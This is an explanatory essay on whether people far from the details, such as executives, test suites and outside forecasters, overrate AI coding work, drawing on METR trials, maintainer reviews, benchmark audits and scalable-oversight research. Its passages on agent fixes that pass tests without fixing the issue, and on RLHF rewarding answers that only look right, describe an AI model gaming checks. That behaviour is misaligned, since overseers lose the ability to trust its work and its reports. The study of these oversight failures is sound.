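# Whether and why overseers far from the details overrate AI work

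## What does it mean to judge AI work from a distance, and when is a rating too high?

The people who decide whether an organisation's AI work is good enough see very different amounts of it. Some do the work together with an AI system or check it line by line. Others see a test result or a summary, or only hear that the job went well. Researchers have compared such judgments in software, law, literature and management, partly to test a common suspicion that people far from the details overrate AI work. Closer inspection often lowers the rating, but sometimes it changes nothing or raises it, and people close to the work also misjudge it. The question bears on scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs.

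People can judge the same AI work from very different distances, as an imaginary case from software shows. A company asks an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task with many steps and returns a result, to fix a fault in its billing program. The agent edits forty lines and submits them as a pull request, a proposed change to a software project. An executive sees only "fault fixed" on a status page. The team's manager reads the agent's own summary, which is clear and correct but incomplete. A tester runs the automated tests, and they all pass. A reviewer reads the forty lines and notices that the agent has copied a tax calculation from elsewhere in the program, which is untidy but works. A year later the tax rate changes. The maintainer, who decides which changes enter the project, updates one copy and misses the other, and the company sends out wrong invoices.

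All five people judged the same change. A hidden defect is a fault that lowers the value of the work and that a given judge does not notice. The duplicated calculation was a hidden defect for the executive, the manager and the tester. The reviewer noticed it but may still have underestimated how much it lowered the work's value.

### Depth, expertise and role

The less of the work a judge sees or can understand, the further they are from the details. This distance has three parts, which usually occur together but don't have to.

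Depth of inspection means what the judge looks at. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) offers a five-step scale for written text: no revision, automated checks only, human review of selected parts, human review of the whole, and validation in several stages or by someone independent. The proposal keeps this scale separate from how finished the text looks, because a polished text has not necessarily been reviewed. For software, the scale needs a further step, which is using the result over time. The maintainer in the billing case learned something from a year of use that the reviewer could only have guessed at.

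Expertise is whether the judge can understand the work. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) reports on a language model's surveys of academic papers. The surveys seemed competent at first and, according to the paper, could easily pass as real scholarship with a reader who did not know the field. Such a reader sees surface quality, meaning fluency, structure, length and a confident tone. Closer checking revealed vague passages that gave readers little way to trace a claim back to its evidence, and one version left out eleven of the assigned papers. Anyone with the list of papers could have found the omissions by ticking them off, so that fault needed depth and hardly any expertise. But only someone who knows a paper can tell whether a vague sentence misrepresents it.

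There are also different kinds of expertise. Anthropic analyzed how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that knowledge of the subject, not skill at programming, made people more effective with the tool. For example, an accountant might well catch a wrong tax rule that a good programmer would accept.

Role is whether the judge did the work, ordered it, approves it, pays for it or inherits it. It does not determine how closely they look. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Addy Osmani (2026), a software engineer who helps build an AI coding tool, writes that not every line gets a careful human read any more. He describes a way of working in which a person still approves every change but decides case by case how carefully to read it. So a senior engineer with twenty years of experience may approve a change from its summary, while a trainee reads every line and understands half. Which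 of them is further from the details depends on which part of distance is meant. Managers and engineers usually differ in all three parts at once, so researchers who find a gap between the two groups cannot tell which part produced it.

### When a rating is too high

Enthusiasm for AI work is not an error in itself, since the work may be good. To call a rating too high, one needs a reference, meaning a measurement or a closer judgment to compare it with. Metrology, the science of measurement, has the same problem with scales and thermometers. The international vocabulary kept by the JCGM, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, expresses an instrument's bias as the "average of replicate indications minus a reference quantity value". Overrating is the same quantity with a person in place of the instrument:

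overrating = average of (rating − reference)

Suppose a manager scores four AI-written changes 8, 7, 9 and 8 out of 10, and engineers who have worked through them settle on 6, 7, 6 and 5. The manager's scores are too high by 2, 0, 3 and 3 points, so the manager overrates by 2 points on average. A second manager gives 8, 5, 8 and 3. Each of these scores is off by two points, but two are too high and two are too low, so the errors average to zero. This manager's scores are too noisy to rely on, but they show no overrating. The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no judgments, where approving work that is wrong is a false acceptance and rejecting work that is right is a false rejection. A judge overrates when false acceptances outnumber false rejections.

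Taste is harder to separate out, because the reference may itself partly reflect taste. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives an idea of how much. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers of three open-source projects to review changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They also rated the average human change about 90% of the way to acceptable, which suggests that much of the disagreement concerned finishing touches. One maintainer's refusal is therefore weak evidence that whoever liked the change overrated it.

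Automated tests can also mislead, in either direction. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that programmers often write tests to validate one particular solution, so the tests can fail a different solution that also works. A judge who rated that solution fairly would appear to have overrated it.

That leaves general leniency. Some people give everything an 8. If the manager in the example overrates human-written changes by 2 points as well, the finding is about the manager and has nothing to do with AI. A claim about AI work in particular needs the difference between two overratings:

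excess for AI = overrating of AI work − overrating of human work

Few discussions of AI hype get as far as this second line, which requires someone to have put human work through the same procedure.

### How studies look for overrating

Some studies compare what a person believes with an outcome that somebody measured. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, did this with 16 developers and 246 real tasks. Their study was a randomised trial, an experiment in which chance decides who or what gets the treatment. The developers listed their tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then settled whether they could use AI on it. Without the coin flip, developers might have kept AI for the easy tasks, and AI would have looked fast because the tasks were short. The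 quantity of interest was

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so that a negative S means time saved. Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. The measured S was +19%: the tasks had taken longer. Their belief was 39 percentage points too favourable.

This kind of comparison has a firm reference, though even here the developers reported their own hours for each task. It cannot show an effect of distance on its own, because these developers were as close to the work as anyone could be and were still wrong. Testing whether distance makes the error worse requires asking people further away the same question. The method also covers only what people can measure, and hours don't measure whether the code will cause trouble next year.

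Other studies give the same work to different people, such as experts and lay readers, and often use blind rating, in which the judges do not know who or what produced each item. For example, in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026), three evaluators with graduate training compared pairs of AI-written news summaries, one of each pair corrected by the researchers' method. The researchers shuffled the order and hid which summary was which, so that nobody would favour the corrected one because of its label. Labelling work as AI-made could raise or lower its ratings, depending on what the reader thinks of AI. Blinding removes the label's effect but not the differences between groups of judges. If lawyers rate a text lower than the public does, they may have seen real errors or they may mark everything harder, and without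 a reference we can't tell which.

The most direct way to test how depth of reading affects ratings is to have judges rate the same work at different depths. The cleanest version randomly assigns similar people to read either the summary or the whole work. Having one person do both requires fewer judges, but a first impression can influence the second rating. The literature-review researchers took roughly this second approach, and their opinion fell when they read more closely. But they did not read a human-written review in the same two ways. Because close readers find faults in almost anything, this experience cannot show that opinions of AI work fall further than opinions of human work.

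METR's study shows why the human control matters. Before any adjustment, the average share of the agents' work that passed automated tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share maintainers would have accepted. But the same maintainers also rejected about a third of the old human changes, all of which pass the tests. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so that an agent at 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. This reduced the average gap to 24.2 points, which means that close to a third of the tests' apparent overrating came from strictness that the maintainers also applied to human code. The control is imperfect because the agents, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had a single attempt, while human developers normally get to respond to feedback, and because some reviewers may have recognised the old human changes.

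A maintainer's view after months of use needs human code as a control just as much. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed lines of code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of the lines that agents wrote, compared with 2.7% of human lines. Later developers changed agent and human lines at statistically indistinguishable rates overall, but made corrective changes to agent lines at a 49% higher rate. Some of the "human" code probably contained undeclared AI help, which would make the measured difference too small.

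Even this kind of reference is open to dispute. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports 88 versions of such an analysis, each with defensible choices. For Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, 22 versions compared code across projects. In 15 of these, agent lines changed sooner than human lines when every line counted as independent evidence. That number fell to 3 when the researchers accounted for single later edits, which often change many lines of one project. When Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's design on their own data, they too found no significant overall difference, but the result for corrective changes depended on how fixes were identified.

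### Ratings as training, and the spread of supervision by summary

Human ratings also shape the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their scores, and training adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. If raters overrate wrong answers that look right, training rewards the model for producing more of them. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argued that AI can do harder tasks as it progresses, but people don't become able to reliably evaluate harder tasks. Leike expects RLHF to start failing when the tasks AI can do become too hard for people to evaluate reliably. This forecast doesn't explain why a rater who sees less would rate work too high rather than too low.

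The growing volume of work is also forcing people away from the details. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the amount of code in each human-submitted change at Meta rose by 105.9% in a year and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, which together mean roughly three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Osmani says of that figure, "Nobody reads eight times as much code carefully." *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) notes that requiring a person to read every line would limit agents' output to the speed of human review.

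Agents also work longer between human checks. Most stretches of work in Claude Code are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the very longest nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users were still paying attention, since they interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, so they seem to have switched to watching and stepping in.

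It is less clear how closely people review AI output. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human ones. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found more comments on agents' pull requests than on human ones. Comments are a rough measure of how closely people look, since a reviewer can read every line and have nothing to say.

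Instead, a busy overseer increasingly looks at evidence the agent supplies. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists passing tests, screenshots and steps for reproducing a fault among the evidence that replaces a person's own checking. Summaries are the most convenient evidence, but Lindberg argues in *The Abstraction Dial* that a language model asked for a more abstract account of a piece of work discards information and replaces it with something closer to the typical case. In the billing program, the copied tax calculation is the kind of detail such a summary would leave out.

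## How wrong were developers and outside experts about the time AI saves?

Time is easier to measure than code quality, so estimates of the time AI saves are a good first test of people's judgment. In their 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues at METR collected these estimates from the developers who did the work and from outside experts who did none of it, and compared both with the hours the tasks took. METR wrote in its 2026 survey of technical workers that it knew of no other study that had measured both beliefs and results for the same people.

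### The 2025 trial

The 16 developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects were about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, split into tasks of about two hours. When the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none if they expected no benefit. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These were leading models in early 2025, and today's are far stronger. When the coin flip ruled AI out, developers could not use any generative AI.

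The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. By chance the AI tasks were slightly harder, judging by how long the developers had expected them to take without AI. A plain comparison of average times shows 34% more time with AI, but it blames AI for some of that extra difficulty. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, a statistical method that separates the effects of several factors:

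log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

Here AI equals 1 when the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The forecast is the developer's own prediction, made before the coin flip, of how long the task would take without AI. The number β therefore compares tasks that the developers had expected to be equally long. Because the equation works with logarithms, one more step turns β into the percentage change in time:

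S = e^β − 1

β and S are both zero if AI makes no difference, and S is negative if AI saves time. With the measured slowdown of 19%, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from +2% to +39%, so the slowdown may have been anything from trivial to severe. But even at +2%, the developers' later belief that AI had saved them 20% would have been off by 22 percentage points.

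Screen recordings are evidence that the slowdown did not come from errors in the hours developers reported. On the same set of tasks, reported times gave a slowdown of 24% and the length of the recordings gave 25%. Becker and colleagues also labelled 143 hours of recordings by hand, noting roughly every ten seconds what the developer was doing. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They were also idle somewhat more often.

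### Why AI slowed the developers down

The slowdown is odd because the developers were free not to use AI. If they had noticed that it was wasting their time, they could have stopped using it, and the slowdown would have been near zero. Becker and colleagues think the slowdown happened partly because developers were over-optimistic and kept using AI in the belief that it was helping.

They found evidence for four other factors. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they had most experience with. The projects were also large and complex, and AI sometimes made edits in unrelated places. Its output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. AI also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, for example that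 a strange-looking line had to stay because older versions of the program depended on it.

This part of the study is much less certain than the slowdown itself. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible factors, found unclear evidence on ten and evidence against six, and warn that they had too few tasks to test subgroups properly. The subgroup results are fragile. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, but then a second developer corrected a mistake about their own experience, which put them in the same group, and the group's estimated gain fell to about zero.

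Ease of work is one of the unclear factors, and it may matter for the misjudgment. Some developers found that tasks took less effort with AI, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. A person can sensibly prefer slower work that is less tiring. Less effort may also have felt like less time, but the trial did not test this.

Most of these factors are features of the setting studied. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with AI saving a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

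### Did the error grow with distance?

The outside experts were 54 machine learning specialists and 34 economists. They received a detailed description of the trial and the projects, and predicted the result. Becker and colleagues offered them money for accuracy, in most cases up to $50.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | A one-hour task would take | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
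| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 46 minutes | 43 |
| Developers, after the study | −20% | 48 minutes | 39 |
| Machine learning experts, forecast | −38% | 37 minutes | 57 |
| Economists, forecast | −39% | 37 minutes | 58 |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes | |

The outside experts, who were furthest from the work, were the most wrong, as we would expect if distance makes people overrate AI. But the experts were forecasting, while the developers' figure of 20% came after months of first-hand experience. A fairer comparison is between the two groups' forecasts. The developers forecast 24% and the experts 38% and 39%, a gap of about 15 points, and the developers still had the advantage of knowing the tasks and the projects.

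The experts may also have relied on earlier research. Published experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% or 56% faster, mostly on artificial tasks that needed little knowledge of an existing project. An expert who relied on those results would have forecast about 38%. In a sense, this would be an effect of distance, because people who cannot see the work have to use other evidence. But that evidence would have raised the forecasts only because it was favourable. After a few years of disappointing studies, the same habit would have made the experts too pessimistic.

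Another reason not to rely much on the ranking is that all the estimates were too optimistic, so whoever was most optimistic was bound to be most wrong. If AI had cut the time by 40%, the experts would have been almost exactly right and the developers would have underrated it. A single trial can show that the experts expected more than the developers did, but not that outsiders usually expect too much.

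The developers' own error is more surprising. Doing the work moved their estimate of the time saved from 24% to 20%, which closed only 4 points of the 43-point gap between it and the measured result. They misjudged the difference that AI made, even though they knew fairly well which tasks would be long. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 would be a perfect match.

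That difference is hard to see even for the developer doing the work, because they do each task only once. Someone who fixes a bug in 70 minutes with AI never finds out that it would have taken 60 without it. Each developer in the study did about 15 tasks, which varied so much in difficulty that a 19% effect would be easy to miss. Inspecting the code more closely would not have helped, because code doesn't show how long the task would have taken without AI.

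### What happened when METR tried again

The tools had changed by late 2025, and METR ran the experiment again, starting that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged the new data an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

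The estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

In a made-up example, a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours with AI. Without AI, eight of them would still take two hours each, and the other two would take 20 hours each. If the developer submits only the eight, the experiment finds no time saved, even though AI cuts the total for all ten from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. In METR's experiment, this selection problem seems to have affected a minority of developers and tasks, so the true bias is likely to be smaller than in the example.

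Other problems made the figures harder to interpret. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people gave up on the long ones, work without AI would look quicker than it was. Developers who started an agent and then switched to another task found it hard to say how much time the first had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people for reasons unrelated to AI.

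The argument from selection assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt their expectations. A reanalysis of the new data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), partly supports the assumption. It found a speedup of 6% across the sample and 12% on the tasks where developers had predicted substantial savings, so the tasks they withheld were probably ones where AI helped more than average. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

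If the figure for returning developers is about right, the belief that AI cuts task time by 20% was badly wrong in early 2025 but roughly correct within a year. People who formed a view of AI tools early and kept it could easily have gone from overrating them to underrating them.

METR has since tried kinds of evidence that are easier to gather. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff working with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model read shortened versions and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time staff actually spent gave a time savings factor of between 1.5 and 13 for the seven people in the sample. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit, partly because the model's estimates were generous. In most of the 34 cases where staff also gave an estimate, the model's was higher. The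 model also tended to count a task as a success if the user left without complaining, and it had no way to detect when a later session undid the work.

Here the judge that saw less did give the higher rating, because the shortened record left out failures. But the judge was a language model, and nobody measured how long the tasks would have taken without AI.

In the newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers gave all participants the same job, speeding up a program that trains AI models, and randomly assigned each person one of two models to work with. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone did the same task, nobody could hold back the tasks where AI helps most. But everyone used AI, so the experiment doesn't show how much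 time either model saves compared with working without it.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Even a perfect measurement of speed would leave open how much more useful work people get done. When AI makes some tasks cheap, people do more of them, including some that were not worth doing before. In a note on this shift between tasks, METR (2026) distinguishes the speed-up on the tasks people used to do, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the gain in value. If people divide their time sensibly, the three fall into a fixed order:

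speed-up on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ speed-up on new tasks

METR gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing code changes. Before AI, a document takes one hour and a code change takes five, so the engineer produces four documents and 0.8 of a code change a day. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour. With the same division of time, the engineer now produces four documents and four code changes.

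With AI, the old day's output would take 4.8 hours instead of 8, a speed-up of 1.67 times. The new day's output would have taken 24 hours without AI, a speed-up of 3 times. METR assumes that the engineer needs both kinds of work and measures value as √(documents × code changes). Value rises from √(4 × 0.8), about 1.79, to √(4 × 4) = 4, a gain of 2.24 times. An engineer who reports being three times as fast and a manager who thinks the team delivers a little over twice as much value would both be right.

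METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that people do only because AI has made it quick. One METR staff member reviewed eight code changes from the transcript study and judged that three and a half of them would never have happened without AI. Those changes accounted for about 47% of the time AI appeared to have saved. The 2025 trial largely avoided counting such tasks because the developers listed their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI.

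METR used this distinction in a survey of 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers, which it ran between February and April 2026. Respondents estimated how much faster AI made their work, and the median answer was 3 times. They also estimated the gain in value in three ways, such as by saying how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire to replace them. The medians for value were between 1.4 and 2 times. The gain in speed is also larger than the gain in value in the engineer's example, so respondents could have given these answers without misjudging anything.

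The value figures themselves may be wrong. The respondents were a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Looking back, the median respondent put the gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. The developers in the 2025 trial believed they had a similar gain at about that time, but AI was slowing them down. The survey's respondents may also have overestimated their gain, although most of them did different work from the developers in the trial.

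METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Two others made claims about AI agents that did not fit METR's sense of what agents could do. A fifth did seem to have agents producing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought this was better described as more output than as more valuable output. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

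In this check, the more distant judges gave the lower ratings. METR saw only finished products and short descriptions, while the respondents knew their own work in detail. METR may therefore have missed real gains that weren't visible in public. Because METR picked the seven respondents for their extreme answers, the check is weak evidence about the median respondent.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They were more likely than the others to know about the 2025 trial, but they were no further from their work. METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but says they may have overcorrected, or their work may offer fewer chances for AI to help.

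### Who gives the best estimate?

AI companies have relied on surveys of their own staff to judge how much AI speeds up their research. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that one such survey provided little evidence. It objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier findings that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

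Two months after that risk report, Anthropic published another poll, in which the median employee reported that AI had multiplied their output by four. Outsiders were sceptical. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times. It uses a strict measure, which is how much faster everyone at the company would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it.

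Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, started instead from the eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model implies that research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Some of the extra code may just be wordier. In the 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks. Kwa's central estimate for the rise in research output is a factor of about 2.5.

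Later in the year, a METR team got access to internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. A company's pace also depends on computing power, so the estimate does not directly confirm or refute the employees' fourfold gain.

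METR's estimate of the speed-up surprised people outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR's estimate is about right, these experts, who had seen less than the insiders, guessed too low, whereas forecasts in the 2025 trial were too high. The estimate is a weak benchmark, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

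For future surveys, METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers how much more value employees create with AI, and giving their answers priority over those of individual workers. METR reasons that these people are closer to decisions about whether spending on AI pays off, so they may have better grounds for their answers and less bias. This would be bad advice if people farther from the details always overrated AI work, since managers usually see less of the work.

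The advice makes more sense given that estimating productivity requires a comparison with work done without AI. A developer knows what went into a task but never sees how the same task would have gone without AI. A manager who has watched several teams before and after they adopted AI can make a comparison, despite knowing less about any one piece of code. Managers may also have a better idea of what the work is worth to the organisation. Neither advantage helps much in judging, for example, whether a code change contains a hidden defect, and a maintainer who reads the change is better placed to do that.

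METR expects this but has not tested it. It included 48 founders and managers in its survey, but asked them about their own productivity, not their staff's. Much also depends on where a manager gets information. A manager who asked the developers in the 2025 trial would have heard that AI was saving them a fifth of their time. Counting activity is also unreliable. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and found that the number of code changes they recorded had risen by 180% by the time they were using autonomous agents, but the gain in finished software was much smaller.

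## Does AI code look better in tests and to novices than to expert reviewers?

Code is better than time savings for testing whether closer inspection lowers people's opinion of AI work, because anyone with access can read a finished code change, but nobody can observe how long the task would have taken without AI. Expert maintainers who read changes by models from 2024 and 2025 accepted far fewer of them than automated tests had passed. There is much less evidence on whether novices rate AI code higher than experts do, because few researchers have asked both to judge the same code.

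### What maintainers found in code that had passed its tests

METR's maintainer study of March 2026 used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in 12 open-source projects. A fix counts as correct if it passes automated tests. The fixes in the study came from five models. The oldest was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four maintainers reviewed 296 of these fixes, including 265 that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed.

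Even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness towards human code, the agents scored about 24 points higher on the tests than with the maintainers. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

The adjustment, which divides an agent's acceptance rate by the 68% for human changes, is rough. It assumes that maintainers refuse good AI changes as often as good human ones, and that they never accept bad ones. Suppose they accept 34% of an agent's changes, and that they do accept one bad change in ten. If g is the share of the agent's changes that are good, then

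0.34 = 0.68 × g + 0.10 × (1 − g)

which gives g ≈ 0.41, so the adjusted score of 50% would flatter the agent. The 68% also comes from only 47 changes. Chance could have moved it by about 13 points in either direction, an uncertainty that METR's margins of error leave out. But even if the true figure were 55%, the average gap between tests and maintainers would still be about 16 points.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere in the program, or passed the tests without fixing the issue. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more cases in which its test-passing code did not fix the issue. An overseer who watched only test scores would have seen a substantial improvement from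 Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of the newer model's work. Most of the improvement came from fixes that now passed the tests and fell short only on code quality.

To allow for refusals over minor problems, METR repeated the comparison with a lower standard, counting a change as good if the maintainer thought it was at least about 80% of the way to acceptable. Around 85% of the human changes met this standard. The agents' scores were still only about half their test scores, so minor problems don't explain the gap.

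Test scores also rose about 10 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate. If that continued, an overseer who relied on tests would be further off with each new model. METR rightly considers this weak evidence. When it included only models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year with a standard error of 12, which is compatible with no difference.

METR does not think the gap shows a limit on what agents can do. The agents had only one attempt, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The fixes were also small, with the original human versions changing about 17 lines on average.

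The study also doesn't isolate the effect of distance from the code, because the maintainers both read the code and knew the project better than almost anyone. Both could have lowered their ratings, and METR didn't have less expert people read the same changes. A novice who read every line might have accepted most of them.

### When the tests are too strict

Tests can also reject good work, but METR found little of this. Maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found a valid fix for only one of those issues. However, people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that reject valid fixes.

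Its intended successor, SWE-Bench Pro, was more flawed. OpenAI audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined these in detail, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. Experienced software engineers, five per task, reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken.

Some of the faults make a test score too low. Overly strict tests require details that the task description never mentions, such as a particular way of implementing a feature. Other descriptions omit requirements that the tests enforce, or point the model towards the wrong behaviour. But tests with low coverage check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers saw low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.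 Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score 70%, so the leading model must have passed some of the broken ones. It may have passed with incomplete fixes or by happening to match details that nobody had asked for. A manager who sees "80%" can't tell whether the score is too high or too low. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro to other developers but withdrew the recommendation after the audit.

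### Newer models and stricter standards

Newer benchmarks are designed to grade code as a maintainer would. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published one called FrontierCode in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, turning their own standards into a list of criteria. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that the maintainer would refuse a change that failed them, and a change that fails any blocker scores zero. The other criteria, such as readability, only add points. Tests check whatever they can, and an AI model grades the rest, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions. No maintainer reads the change, so the score is a prediction of what a maintainer would think of it.

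Such criteria can catch faults that a test comparing only the printed output would miss. In one task, the project wanted every warning to go through a single new function, and the maintainer had made this a blocker. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same message either way, but if somebody later changes where the function sends its warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. Like the copied tax calculation in the billing program, the fault does no harm until someone edits the code.

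Opus 4.8 led the first results, scoring 51.8% on all 150 tasks but only 13.4% on the hardest 50. Models have improved quickly since then, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard in October with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of its criteria check for thoroughness, such as whether a model fixes a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
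|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 were about 10 points apart on the older version and are 28 points apart on the new one, while SWE-2 has dropped from near the top to about half the leader's score. A buyer relying on the older results would have thought these models much closer than they look under the newer criteria. The tasks also became larger, so the scores can't show how much of the change came from stricter inspection and how much from harder tasks.

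Opus 5.5's 45.5% is an average score, not the share of its changes that a maintainer would merge. That share is always at least as high as the score, because a change that fails a blocker scores zero, while one that clears every blocker can still earn less than full points. For example, if a model submits one change that fails a blocker and another that clears every blocker and earns 90% of the points, its average score is 45%, but half of its changes are good enough to merge.

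The benchmark's standard may also be higher than the one people apply to each other's code. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and the audits behind these revisions often found special cases that the human code had overlooked. Some of the original human changes would presumably lose points too. Without their scores as a control, like METR's 68%, a low score for AI doesn't show that AI code is worse than what maintainers usually accept. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in which faults count.

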